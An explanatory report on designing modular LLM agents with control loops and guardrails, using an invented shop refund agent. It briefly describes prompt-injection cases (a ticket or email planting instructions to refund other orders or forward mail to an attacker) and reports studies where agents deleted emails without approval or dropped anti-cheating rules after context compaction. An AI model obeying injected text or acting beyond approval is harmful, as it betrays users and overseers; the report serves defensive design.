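# Modular LLM agents with control loops and built-in guardrails: how they are designed and what the designs cost and protect

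## The parts of an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a large language model that software calls repeatedly until a task is finished, with tools that let the model act. Such agents write and test code, search the web, file expenses and answer customers. Because the model chooses its own steps, no one can list in advance everything it will do. Designers have responded by dividing the system into parts that plan, act, check and grant permission, and by building limits into the software around the model. Testing has to show whether this makes agents more reliable and safer, how much time and money it takes, and how much work the agents refuse. Any improvement might also come from better models rather than from the design, and a stronger model in a plain loop might do as well.

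### The model and the harness

A language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of text. Given some text, it produces more, with some randomness in the choice of words. Weber (2026) states in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the model therefore cannot act, and the surrounding software has to carry out whatever the model's text calls for.

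In this invented example, a shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company published in December 2024, describes customer support as a natural use for agents, with tools for order history and refunds. The shop's agent has four tools. `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `get_order` looks up what the customer bought and paid, `issue_refund` sends money back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. The shop allows at most 100 dollars per refund, and this limit doesn't apply to the total per customer or per day. Anyone can write a ticket, so the agent regularly reads text from strangers. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that take action. Here, the first two tools fetch data and the last two take action. A mistaken lookup does little harm, but a mistaken refund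 or email affects people outside the shop as soon as it is sent.

A tool call is text in an agreed format. When the model's output contains something like `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=38)`, the software recognises the format, runs the payment function and adds the result to the text for the model's next call. The software, not the model, holds the payment code and the passwords. No refund is made until that code runs, so designers can add a check before it does. This check sits at the enforcement point, the place between agent and tool where code allows or blocks a call.

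The context window is the text a model can take in at one call. For the refund agent, it holds the shop's instructions, descriptions of the four tools, the ticket, and the calls and results so far. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the software puts it back into the window. Everything in the window is text, so the shop's rule about 100 dollars and a stranger's complaint appear side by side in the same form. Text that someone other than the agent's user or operator may have written is untrusted data. Prompt injection occurs when untrusted data contains instructions that turn the model from its task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent searching an inbox where one email contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an attacker. Similarly, a ticket to the shop about a broken mug could end with an instruction to refund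 three other orders as well.

The software around the model is called the harness, but definitions of it vary. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, tools, context-window management and guardrails. The company's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published a week later, uses the word only for instructions and guardrails and treats tools and environment as separate components. The broader definition is more convenient because it leaves only two things to compare, the model and everything else. *Agent Harness Design* also notes that a harness is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone. Those assumptions become outdated as models improve, so a part that was useful two years ago may now be unnecessary.

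### Workflows and agents

Much of the software that vendors sell as agentic does not let the model control the process at all. *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by whether the model has this control. In a workflow, models and tools follow code paths that a programmer wrote in advance, while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools.

A workflow would handle the refund job the same way each time. Code reads the ticket and fetches the order, a single model call sorts the complaint into "broken", "late" or "other", and code pays the refund or passes the ticket to a clerk. In an agent, the model reads the ticket and picks the next call itself. Suppose a customer writes that two parcels from two orders were swapped and only one of them was damaged. The workflow has no branch for that, so it passes the ticket to a clerk. The agent can call `get_order`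 twice and work out which item to refund, but because it picks its own calls, it could also call `issue_refund` twice.

Weber offers a practical test based on the number of model calls per task. In a workflow the process fixes that number, but in a loop where the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats, the model's output determines when the calls end. The meaning of "agent" is not settled, however. Weber's minimal definition covers any prompt-and-response component, with or without tools, so it would include the sorting step in the workflow. Arguments about autonomy need the stricter sense, a model in a loop with tools, because the model decides what happens next only in such a loop.

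Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works. Workflows are predictable on well-defined tasks, while agents cost more and their errors can compound from step to step. A shop whose support tickets are nearly all refund requests for broken items may not need an agent.

### The modules and what passes between them

Most descriptions of agents list similar modules. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives a full list, which fits the refund agent fairly well. Suppose a customer reports in ticket 902 that a 38-dollar mug from order 4417 arrived in pieces.

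| Module | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Goal manager | The ticket and the shop's policy | A goal with its limits: settle ticket 902, refund at most 100 dollars |
| Planner | The goal and relevant facts from memory | A sequence of steps: look up the order, confirm the price, refund, write to the customer |
| Tool router | One step of the plan | A complete call: `issue_refund`, order 4417, 38 dollars |
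| Verifier | A plan or a proposed call | A verdict with a reason: the amount matches the order |
| Executor | A call that has passed its checks | The payment system's result, or an error |
| Memory | Results of this run and records of earlier ones | The facts that the next decision needs |
| Safety supervisor | Failed checks and running totals of steps, time and money | Leave to continue, a halt, or a handover to a person |

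In Nowaczyk's own example, where more is at stake, an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of autonomous vehicles receives an over-temperature alert. The planner hypothesises that recent fast charging and hot weather have unbalanced the cells. It proposes to fetch thermal maps, run a simulation and, if the risk is too high, reduce the vehicle's power. The verifier checks the hypothesis against known failure modes and the proposed calls against policy. The execution gateway, Nowaczyk's name for the executor together with its checks, validates the parameters and runs the simulation in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. The supervisor authorises the power reduction, which is reversible, only after these steps. If any check fails, the system stops and a person gets a short explanation.

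The format of the messages between components matters at least as much as the components themselves. A planner can write loosely, but the router has to fill in a schema, a declared list of fields with a type for each. "Refund the customer generously" does not fit a field that takes a number, so the call fails with an error that the planner can read, and no money moves. A schema also lets code compare values, such as checking that 38 is less than 100, regardless of the surrounding text. Nowaczyk summarizes this arrangement as "models propose, architectures dispose" and claims more broadly that reliability is chiefly a property of the architecture.

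The table lists jobs, and one component can do several of them. Anthropic's guide describes typical agents as little more than models using tools in a loop. In a small refund agent, a single model call would do both the planning and the routing, a short piece of code would be the executor, and there would be no verifier. Separating the jobs mainly helps to locate faults. If a customer receives 83 dollars for a 38-dollar mug, an engineer can use logs from separate modules to check whether the planner misread the order, the router swapped two digits or the verifier approved the wrong amount.

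### Older designs behind the list

Nearly all of this division comes from work on robots and software agents that predates LLM agents. From the 1980s onwards, engineers in those fields sorted their designs into three kinds.

Reactive designs tie each perception directly to an action, by fixed rules or a learned policy. They are fast but cannot plan ahead, and they do badly when the right action depends on something they cannot observe. Deliberative designs keep an explicit model of the world and search it for a plan. Their decisions can be explained, but the plan may become outdated as conditions change, or the planner may miss its deadline. Hybrid designs put quick rules underneath and slow planning on top. Nowaczyk considers them the most practical template for LLM agents and says they fail mostly because it is unclear which layer has authority and when one should hand over to the other.

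The refund agent with its limit is a hybrid. The 100-dollar check is a reactive rule that applies to one call at a time, ignores the customer's story, and always gives the same result for the same call. The model above it is deliberative in a loose sense.

The belief-desire-intention model, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described in a 1995 paper, gives a more detailed account of the deliberating layer. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the goals it could pursue, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. Nowaczyk maps beliefs onto memory, desires onto goals and constraints, and intentions onto active plans and queued tool calls. For ticket 902, the belief is that order 4417 cost 38 dollars, the desire is to settle the ticket within policy, and the intention is to refund and then write.

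Commitment is the part of this tradition most worth keeping. An agent holds to an intention until a stated condition fails, for instance when `get_order` shows that the shop has already refunded the mug, rather than replanning at every disturbance. Engineers wrote the beliefs and plans in older systems as explicit data, whereas an LLM drafts them as free text that may be wrong. Nowaczyk therefore wants explicit rules in the architecture to determine when a draft becomes a commitment and when the agent should drop it.

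### What counts as a guardrail

A guardrail is a check or limit that can block, change or hold an agent's input, action or output. The shop could block a refund of 140 dollars, remove a card number from an outgoing email, or hold a refund until a clerk has looked at it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* shows a hold on a tool that cancels orders. The model can still decide to cancel an order, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the cancellation. A guardrail can err by blocking or flagging a harmless action, which is a false alarm, or by letting a harmful one through, which is a miss.

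Papers use the term "guardrail" differently. *guardscope* (2026) introduces guardrails as tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs against content and safety policies. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) likewise places "content guardrails" between the model and the user, and distinguishes them from control over what the model's proposals may do to a business system. The two overlap in practice, since the paper lists NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit, among the content guardrails but notes that it also has rails for execution. The definition above covers both kinds of control, but not prompt constraints, which *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) also counts as guardrails.

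A prompt instruction is not a guardrail because it cannot stop an action. "Never refund more than 100 dollars" is text in the context window, and the model will usually follow it. *Trustworthy agents in practice* does not distinguish instructions from guardrails when it describes a harness that might tell Claude, Anthropic's model, to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Such a rule is an instruction when it is written in the prompt, but it becomes a guardrail when code checks the amount before `issue_refund` runs, because a persuasive ticket cannot override the check.

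In safety training, developers fine-tune the model itself on examples of good conduct, or reward answers that human raters prefer, to make it less likely to take harmful actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) accepts that this training makes unsafe actions less likely but argues that it cannot guarantee that they won't happen, because a language model's output is probabilistic. The argument is sound, but it also applies to guardrails that are themselves language models, even though they sit outside the agent. The paper treats these guardrails as a separate class from rules in code.

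People can also make the opposite mistake and take a working guardrail as proof that the model is well behaved. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a blocked action shows that something intervened at execution but does not show whether the model is aligned, and that evaluators rarely measure attempted violations. If the refund agent tries thirty times in a week to pay out more than 100 dollars and the check stops it each time, the shop loses no money, but it should worry about the model, because an agent that keeps trying may find a route without a check.

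Finally, an evaluation measures behaviour without changing the run. *ADMITBench* (2026), which judges advice that language models give in industrial settings, describes itself as an offline evaluation framework and not an online guardrail, even though a hard failure at any one of its gates leaves the advice without an overall ranking. The difference is where a check runs and whether it can block an action. The same line of code that compares an amount with 100 is an evaluation when the shop runs it over last month's logs, and a guardrail when it can stop a payment before the agent's request reaches the payment system.

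A verifier judges whether a plan or action is correct or executable before it runs. It is a guardrail if the executor cannot proceed without its approval, but an adviser if it only returns comments that the planner is free to ignore.

### Reliable, safe, secure

Nowaczyk defines reliability as consistently achieving intended outcomes under stated conditions, within acceptable bounds of safety, security, data protection and resource use. This definition is sensible for an engineer signing off a whole system, but it is too broad for weighing evidence. In a narrower sense, reliability means doing the intended thing consistently, within stated limits, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Safety concerns harm from any cause, and security concerns whether the system withstands attempts to misuse it.

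Suppose the shop sells small electric heaters and has instructed its agent to refund any item under 100 dollars that a customer reports as faulty, apologise and close the ticket. In one month, forty customers write that the same heater caught fire. The agent refunds each of them correctly and sends a polite email. It is perfectly reliable by the shop's standard, and its security has not failed, because nobody attacked it. But the heater is still on sale, and no one at the shop has heard about the fires. A less reliable agent that mishandled a few of those tickets and left them for a clerk might have done less harm.

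Each of these properties therefore has to be measured separately. A change to the harness may increase the share of tickets that get the same result in repeated runs without changing the share of malicious tickets that succeed.

### How common the parts are

Few counts of real agent designs exist, and the best available cover only security agents. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 on agents that do security work, such as finding vulnerabilities, testing defences and repairing code. They classed 91 percent of the designs as modular pipelines, 15 percent as having a critic, verifier or judge, and 13 percent as having a guardrail or policy enforcement layer. A design could fall into more than one category, but only two papers were in both of the last two.

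Nie and colleagues put 88 percent of the papers under "planner + actor", in which, despite the name, the same model plans the steps and issues the commands. Modular designs in this literature more often separate stages of work than powers. RepoAudit, which looks for bugs in code repositories, is one of the systems with a real check. One part explores the code and proposes bugs, and a validator tests whether the data could flow as claimed before the system accepts a report.

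Nie and colleagues conclude from their survey that the field has built agents able to act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. The 13 percent figure is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The figure could be too low, because they recorded only what a paper explicitly describes, and a prototype that ran on an isolated test machine may have had limits that nobody wrote up. It could also be too high, because the thirteen include Agent Security Bench, which is a benchmark of attacks and defences rather than a guarded agent in service. Commercial systems may look quite different, since a shop, unlike a research group, has reasons to cap refunds.

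Whether guardrails belong in such a count is also debatable. Weber leaves them out of the architecture and compares guardrail agents to logging or authorisation in conventional software, which a designer can add to any system without altering it. Nowaczyk would build the checks into the interfaces from the start. The refund limit partly supports both views. Anyone could add the line of code that compares a refund with 100, but it protects the shop only if every refund already passes through the one place where that line runs.

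## How the control loop chooses, retries and stops

The line of code that compares a refund with 100 dollars runs inside a control loop, which repeats a cycle of model call, tool call and result until the run ends. A loop that works when nothing goes wrong takes about fifteen lines. Most of the design effort goes into handling failed calls, lost replies and agents that do not stop.

### One ticket, step by step

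In pseudocode, the shop's loop looks like this:

```
context = shop_instructions + tool_descriptions + "Settle ticket 902"
steps = 0

while true:
    if steps == 12 or minutes_used > 5 or model_cost > 0.50:
        return hand_over_to_clerk("budget used up")

    output = model(context)           # a thought, usually with a tool call
    if output has no tool call:
        return output                 # the model treats the job as done

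    if passes_checks(output.call):    # the enforcement point
        result = run(output.call)
    else:
        result = "refused, with the reason"

    context = context + output + result
    steps = steps + 1
```

For the broken 38-dollar mug, a run without trouble takes five passes.

| Pass | Thought | Call | Result | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what the customer wants | `read_ticket(902)` | A mug from order 4417 arrived in pieces | Complaint known, nothing paid |
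| 2 | Check the price and any earlier refund | `get_order(4417)` | One mug, 38 dollars, no refund so far | Amount known, nothing paid |
| 3 | Broken and under 100 dollars, so refund it | `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=38)` | Paid | 38 dollars gone, customer not yet told |
| 4 | Tell the customer | `send_email(...)` | Sent | Customer told |
| 5 | Nothing left to do | None | None | Run over, 4 of 12 steps used |

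The model rereads the whole context on every pass, so later steps tend to cost more. The run ends when the model produces text without a tool call, and nothing in this loop confirms that the ticket is settled.

### ReAct and what came after

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, to alternate between thoughts and actions. A thought adds text that later steps can use, but it changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the model solved 71 percent of games with the best of six prompts that included thoughts, and 45 percent with the best prompt that included only actions.

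It is less clear why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to the solved examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the test tasks. It finds that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explains the gains. The loop is still used despite this criticism, perhaps because any agent that uses tools has to read results before it goes on.

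Yao and colleagues gave their agent tools to search Wikipedia, move objects in a game or buy goods in a simulated shop. Mistakes could not hurt anyone, so the loop needed little protection beyond a cap on steps. Harnesses for agents that handle money or run for hours have added limits on time and cost, safe retries, summaries of old context and detectors for repeated calls.

### Budgets and stopping rules

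A step limit stops an agent that keeps making calls, but it won't stop a single call that hangs for an hour, so the loop needs a time limit. It also needs a spending limit, because a huge context can make a few steps expensive.

A budget that is too tight cuts off runs that would have succeeded. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on one of their two question-answering tasks and five on the other, and found that allowing more would not have helped. Only 0.84 percent of correct runs on the first task took all seven steps, and only 1.33 percent on the second took all five. The shop could also base its cap on the length of past runs that a clerk judged correct, with some extra steps for cases like the customer whose two parcels were swapped.

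Agent frameworks, the libraries programmers use to build harnesses, offer such caps. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. But programmers still write loops without effective limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call models or tools repeatedly without such a limit, and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Seventeen were retries without a cap, and sixteen were tool calls that continued as long as the model kept generating them. In a virtual-assistant blueprint from NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty output, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the context and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

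Many of these gaps are easy to overlook because a limit exists but covers the wrong loop. Suppose a programmer changes the shop's `model(context)` to retry whenever the output is malformed. Those retries happen inside a single pass, so `steps` never advances and the cap of 12 never applies. The time and cost limits in this pseudocode don't stop the retries either, because the code checks them only at the top of the loop. Hou and colleagues advise developers never to rely on the model to eventually stop calling tools, and to give every retry path its own cap and timeout.

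Fewer than one project in a hundred had a confirmed case, but the scan finds only faults visible in source code, and a review of alerts from two other methods found seven loops it had missed. The scan also identifies only loops that could run away and doesn't measure what anyone has been billed for them.

### Retrying without paying twice

Suppose that on pass 3 the payment system pays the customer the 38 dollars, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the harness. The harness gets only a timeout, which would also happen if the request had been lost. Retrying may therefore pay the customer twice, and giving up may leave the customer with nothing.

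An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. `get_order` is already idempotent, and an idempotency key makes `issue_refund` idempotent too. The key is a label that the harness attaches to each request. The payment system stores the key with the outcome, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored outcome without moving any money.

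Giving every tool call a fresh random label prevents duplicate refunds after a dropped connection, because the harness resends the same call under the same label. It doesn't prevent a duplicate if the model mistakenly repeats the refund request on pass 9, because that is a new call with a new label. A label built from the order and the item, such as `refund-4417-mug`, covers both cases. However, it occasionally causes a legitimate refund to be treated as a duplicate, for instance when the shop first refunds half the price and later agrees to refund the rest.

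Rollback means undoing what a failed run has already done. A database can group several changes into one transaction and cancel them together, but payments and emails rarely work that way. For these, the shop needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. For example, it could charge the customer 38 dollars to reverse a mistaken refund, though the customer may object. No tool can unsend an email, so it is better to write to the customer only after the payment system has confirmed the refund.

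When a run can neither continue nor undo its work, it should halt safely by taking no further action and leaving a state that a person can take over. If the budget runs out after pass 3, the customer has received the money but not the message. A handover note with only the words "budget used up" could lead the clerk to pay again. The note has to list which actions succeeded, which failed and which have an unknown outcome.

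Nowaczyk recommends all of these measures and places idempotency keys, timeouts and compensating actions between the tool router and the sandboxed executor. He offers them as design guidance, not measured results. An experiment is hardly needed to justify idempotency keys, but how often agents repeat a payment without them is still unknown.

### What a summary leaves out

A day's queue of tickets handled in a single session may not fit in the context window. When the context grows too long, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, say it usually starts when the window is 90 to 95 percent full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that compact well before that, because models lose accuracy as the context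 grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information.

Suppose that at the third ticket a clerk types, "Hold all kettle refunds until I've spoken to the supplier." Forty tickets later, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary that lists the settled tickets, the next ticket in the queue and the usual wording of the emails, but omits the clerk's instruction. The summary looks complete because the next ticket doesn't concern kettles. When a kettle ticket arrives, the agent pays the refund at once. The 100-dollar limit still applies because it is enforced in code.

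*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the compaction summary had left out the instruction. When the experimenters restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so losing the instruction explains much of the unapproved deletion but not all.

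Better models lose fewer instructions when summarising their context. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet, and a summarising prompt that explicitly asked them to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Losses accumulate because each summary builds on the one before. On average across the models, 0.92 rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 by the tenth. Task scores hardly depended on how early the harness began summarising, at least for the two models with the largest context windows, so a team that tracked only completed tasks would not notice the missing rules.

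Estimates of how many instructions are lost vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that only 17 percent survived on average in their main experiments, while Salle and colleagues found that 81 percent did in real coding sessions. Wang's team mostly tested open-weight models and placed each instruction once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. Salle's team counted every kind of user constraint, including feature requirements. Summaries omitted only 6 percent of those, but 37 percent of instructions about what not to touch.

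*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users after compaction that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". *RECAP* (2026) goes further and keeps the original task prompt next to the summary, which would preserve the shop's opening instructions but not the clerk's later remark about kettles. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, collect the constraints in a separate list and append that list to every summary. With this method, more than 90 percent of the constraints survived.

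### Going in circles and giving up early

Lost context also makes agents repeat themselves. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result, so checking a parcel twice doesn't count if the parcel has moved in between. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history and in 57.3 percent when the harness summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens. Commercial harnesses would use a far higher threshold, so these rates are weak evidence about products, but three Gemini models also looped more often with summarised history. A further test suggests that the missing record of earlier calls is the cause. With the latest call deleted from its context, the model repeated that call 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent when the record was kept.

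Looping runs of Qwen3-8B took about ten more actions and used 11,000 more tokens than its other runs. Across six models, 59.5 percent of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4 percent of the rest. Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, and attempts to remove loops suggest that they partly do. When the harness blocked duplicate calls, Qwen3-8B's success rate barely changed, rising from 25.1 to 25.3 percent. Training the model on its own loops cut looping to 6.1 percent and steps by two thirds, but success rose only to 25.9 percent. The same training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Removing loops reliably saves money, but it makes an agent more successful only if the model can use the freed steps well.

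Agents also stop too soon, though figures for this are harder to find. On PaperBench, where agents have to reproduce machine-learning research, Salle and colleagues used a harness that responds to any message without a tool call by telling the agent to take the next step and that it has plenty of time. This suits research, but a refund agent that kept getting these prompts after settling ticket 902 might look for something else to refund. The shop would do better to let the run end only when the payment record contains a refund and the mail log contains a message, or when the agent hands the ticket to a clerk.

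### How small errors add up

A common argument holds that long runs must fail because small errors compound. It rests on four premises:

1. The task takes 50 steps, and every one of them has to be right.
2. Each step goes right with a probability of 0.99.
3. An error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
4. No error can be repaired.

If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of completing 50 steps without one is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that it falls below one half at 69 steps. If checks catch and repair 80 percent of errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step drops from 0.01 to 0.002, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises to 0.998^50, or about 90 percent. If the checks repair only half of the errors, it is about 78 percent.

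Only some tasks require every step to be right. The mug task takes five passes, which gives a 95 percent chance of getting every step right even without repairs. An agent that settles twenty tickets in one session takes about a hundred passes, but a mistake on the seventh ticket doesn't necessarily affect the eighth.

If errors at different steps aren't independent, a run can be more or less likely to succeed than the independence assumption predicts. Suppose the agent never errs on half of all tasks and succeeds at each step with a probability of 0.98 on the other half. The average per step is still 0.99, but 68 percent of 50-step runs succeed instead of 60 percent, because the errors are concentrated in the same runs. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares the prediction with real agents on chains of dependent subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of subtasks on their own, which predicts that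 it would complete about 35 percent of chains of twenty, but it completed 72.7 percent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain can pass despite an error that would have failed the subtask on its own. The result is therefore evidence against the prediction's assumptions taken together, but we can't tell from it which one is wrong.

Errors can also lead to more errors, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes the closest thing to a controlled test, in which Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. Accuracy on later steps fell. A manual review in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found something similar in roughly 20 to 48 percent of failures on three agent benchmarks, though judging single steps there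 is subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, also concludes that real success rates fall both above and below the simple curve.

Agents can repair some errors, so the assumption that they can repair none is too strong. If the refund agent mistypes an order number, `get_order` returns "not found" and the model tries again, using only one extra step. But the 80 percent repair rate is also an assumption, and agents left to themselves may repair far fewer errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In the paper's model, whether long runs succeed depends mainly on the rate at which agents detect and repair errors.

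### New information and second thoughts

The problems an agent can detect depend on what it reads after acting. A database reply or a failed test adds facts that were not in the context before. When the model rereads its own work, it has only the facts it already had. Rereading can catch a copying error, such as writing 83 where the order says 38, but it cannot reveal an event missing from the context, such as a refund a colleague issued that morning.

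Yao and colleagues compared a model that only reasoned with an agent that could look things up, using questions that require several Wikipedia articles. The model invented facts or reasoning in 56 percent of its failures, while the agent did so in none of its sampled failures. Even so, the agent answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 27.4 percent against 29.4 percent. In 23 percent of its failures, the search returned nothing useful and the agent then struggled to recover.

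Repeating the same reasoning does not make up for a missing fact. *LEAD* (2026), which studies long puzzles without tools, finds that if a model consistently gets one step wrong, success is practically impossible, even with a majority vote over several attempts. When Chen and colleagues had a stuck agent reflect on its situation, it looped in 55.3 percent of runs, down from 57.3 percent, and did not solve more tasks. After a payment times out, the refund agent should therefore call `get_order` again to check whether the money has gone out, because it cannot find that out by reasoning about the timeout.

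## Separating planning from acting

An agent in a plain ReAct loop picks one call at a time, so nobody knows in advance which calls it will make. In plan-then-execute, a planner writes all the steps before an executor carries them out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for engineers, recommends this design for finance and other fields where people need to predict and audit what an agent does. The plan can be a numbered list, a JSON object or a graph of which steps depend on which. The executor can be a smaller model or even plain code, because the planner has already made the hard decisions.

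### The refund plan before anything happens

Suppose customers fill in a form that asks for a category and an order number, and ticket 902 arrives under "damaged item". Before any tool runs, the shop's planner could write this:

```
{
  "goal": "Settle ticket 902",
  "steps": [
    {"id": "E1", "tool": "read_ticket",  "ticket": 902},
    {"id": "E2", "tool": "get_order",    "order": "E1.order"},
    {"id": "E3", "tool": "issue_refund", "order": "E1.order",
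                 "amount": "E2.price",   "at_most": 100,
                 "only_if": "E2.refunded == 0"},
    {"id": "E4", "tool": "send_email",   "to": "E2.customer",
                 "text": "We have refunded E3.amount dollars"}
  ],
  "if_a_step_fails": "stop and hand over to a clerk"
}
```

Because the plan is data, ordinary code can inspect it. A few lines can confirm that it contains only one refund, that the refund goes to the order named on the form, and that the email goes to the customer who placed that order. The code can also calculate the plan's worst case, which is 100 dollars in refunds, four tool calls and the model call that produced the plan. The ReAct loop is capped at twelve steps and 100 dollars per refund, so its worst case is twelve refunds totaling 1,200 dollars.

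A clerk can approve the plan as it stands, but only for "up to 100 dollars", because nobody has looked up the price yet. If the clerk wants to see the exact amount, the harness can run the first two steps, which only fetch data, then fill in 38 dollars and ask for approval before running the third.

The labels `E1` to `E4` are placeholders for results that do not exist yet. *ReWOO* (2023), an early agent design by Xu, Peng and colleagues, used placeholders in this way. Its planner writes all the steps at once, its workers run the tools and replace the placeholders with the results, and a final model call reads the plan with its results and writes the answer. If a step needs judgement, such as finding an order number in a rambling complaint, the plan can include a model call that takes an earlier result as input.

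ReWOO saves tokens because the model doesn't process everything again after each tool call. If the shop's instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens, the five-pass loop that resolved the mug ticket processes them five times, for a total of 10,000 tokens, while a ReWOO planner processes them once.

### Fixed, revised and nested plans

A ReAct agent can also have a plan in its prompt. The model writes the plan, the harness adds it to the context, and the usual loop runs. The model may or may not follow the plan, whereas in plan-then-execute the executor takes the next step from the plan itself.

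Some designs allow replanning, in which the planner rewrites the remaining steps after an unexpected result. In hierarchical planning, an orchestrator splits the goal into subgoals and gives each one to a worker, which may make its own plan or run its own loop. The designs differ most when something unexpected happens, such as when `get_order` shows that a colleague has already refunded half the price of the mug.

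| Arrangement | What determines the next call | What happens after the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | The model, on every pass | The model may refund the other 19 dollars, or all 38 as the plan proposed |
| Fixed plan | The plan | The condition on `E3` fails and a clerk gets the ticket |
| Plan with replanning | The plan, until the planner rewrites it | The planner changes the amount to 19 dollars and the run continues |
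| Hierarchical plan | The worker responsible for the payment | The worker decides what the shop owes and reports to the orchestrator |

The fixed plan stops here only because the planner included a condition about earlier refunds. Without it, the executor would have paid the full 38 dollars. A fixed plan is easy to review and predict, but it no longer fits when a tool returns something the plan does not cover. Del Rosario and colleagues consider this rigidity good for predictability and security, but a flaw when the first plan is wrong and the agent cannot replan.

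Replanning lets the agent finish more unusual tickets, but the more the planner can change without approval, the less the clerk can rely on the approved plan. The clerk approved one refund on one order. If the planner can rewrite the steps after reading the ticket, the run could end with two refunds on other orders, and instructions hidden in the ticket could influence the new plan. The shop could let the planner drop a step or lower an amount without asking, and require fresh approval for any other change.

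Del Rosario and colleagues also say that planning first makes agents cheaper and improves their reasoning. They cite other work for both claims and don't measure either.

### Route planning with and without a fixed plan

*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, each as a ReAct agent and as a plan-and-execute agent, which writes its plan before acting. The 7,098 test tasks came from real requests to Amap, a Chinese map service, such as a request for a driving route to an airport without toll roads. The map tools returned recorded answers, so traffic could not change between runs. Each agent had at most ten steps, and a run passed only if the result met all of the user's constraints.

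Seven of the models passed more tasks with ReAct, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the small Qwen3-4B passed more with plan-and-execute. On average, the models passed 64.3 percent of tasks with ReAct and 62.6 percent with plan-and-execute, but the difference was larger for some models. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 69.1 to 62.8 percent when it had to plan first, while Qwen3-4B rose from 53.8 to 59.6 percent.

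ReAct used about 35 percent more input tokens than separate planning did. The reduction from planning depended heavily on the model, ranging from about 1 percent with Qwen3-30B-A3B to almost half with Qwen3-4B.

Song and colleagues attribute ReAct's lead to its ability to adjust after each result, and their detailed scores fit this explanation. With plan-and-execute, all 11 models were better at extracting the user's constraints but selected a smaller share of the required tools. A plan written before any results come in may omit a lookup that turns out to be necessary. Plan-and-execute did best on requests with explicit preferences, such as avoiding motorways, where the user states the main difficulty at the outset.

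### Finding faults in cloud systems

In an investigation, the next useful question often depends on the last answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 754 recorded faults in two cloud systems, OnlineBoutique with 11 services and TrainTicket with 41. The agents queried logs, settings and connections, then had to name the faulty component and the type of fault. The study compared five ways of organising this work, giving each the same model, GLM-5.1, the same recorded evidence and up to 50 diagnostic calls.

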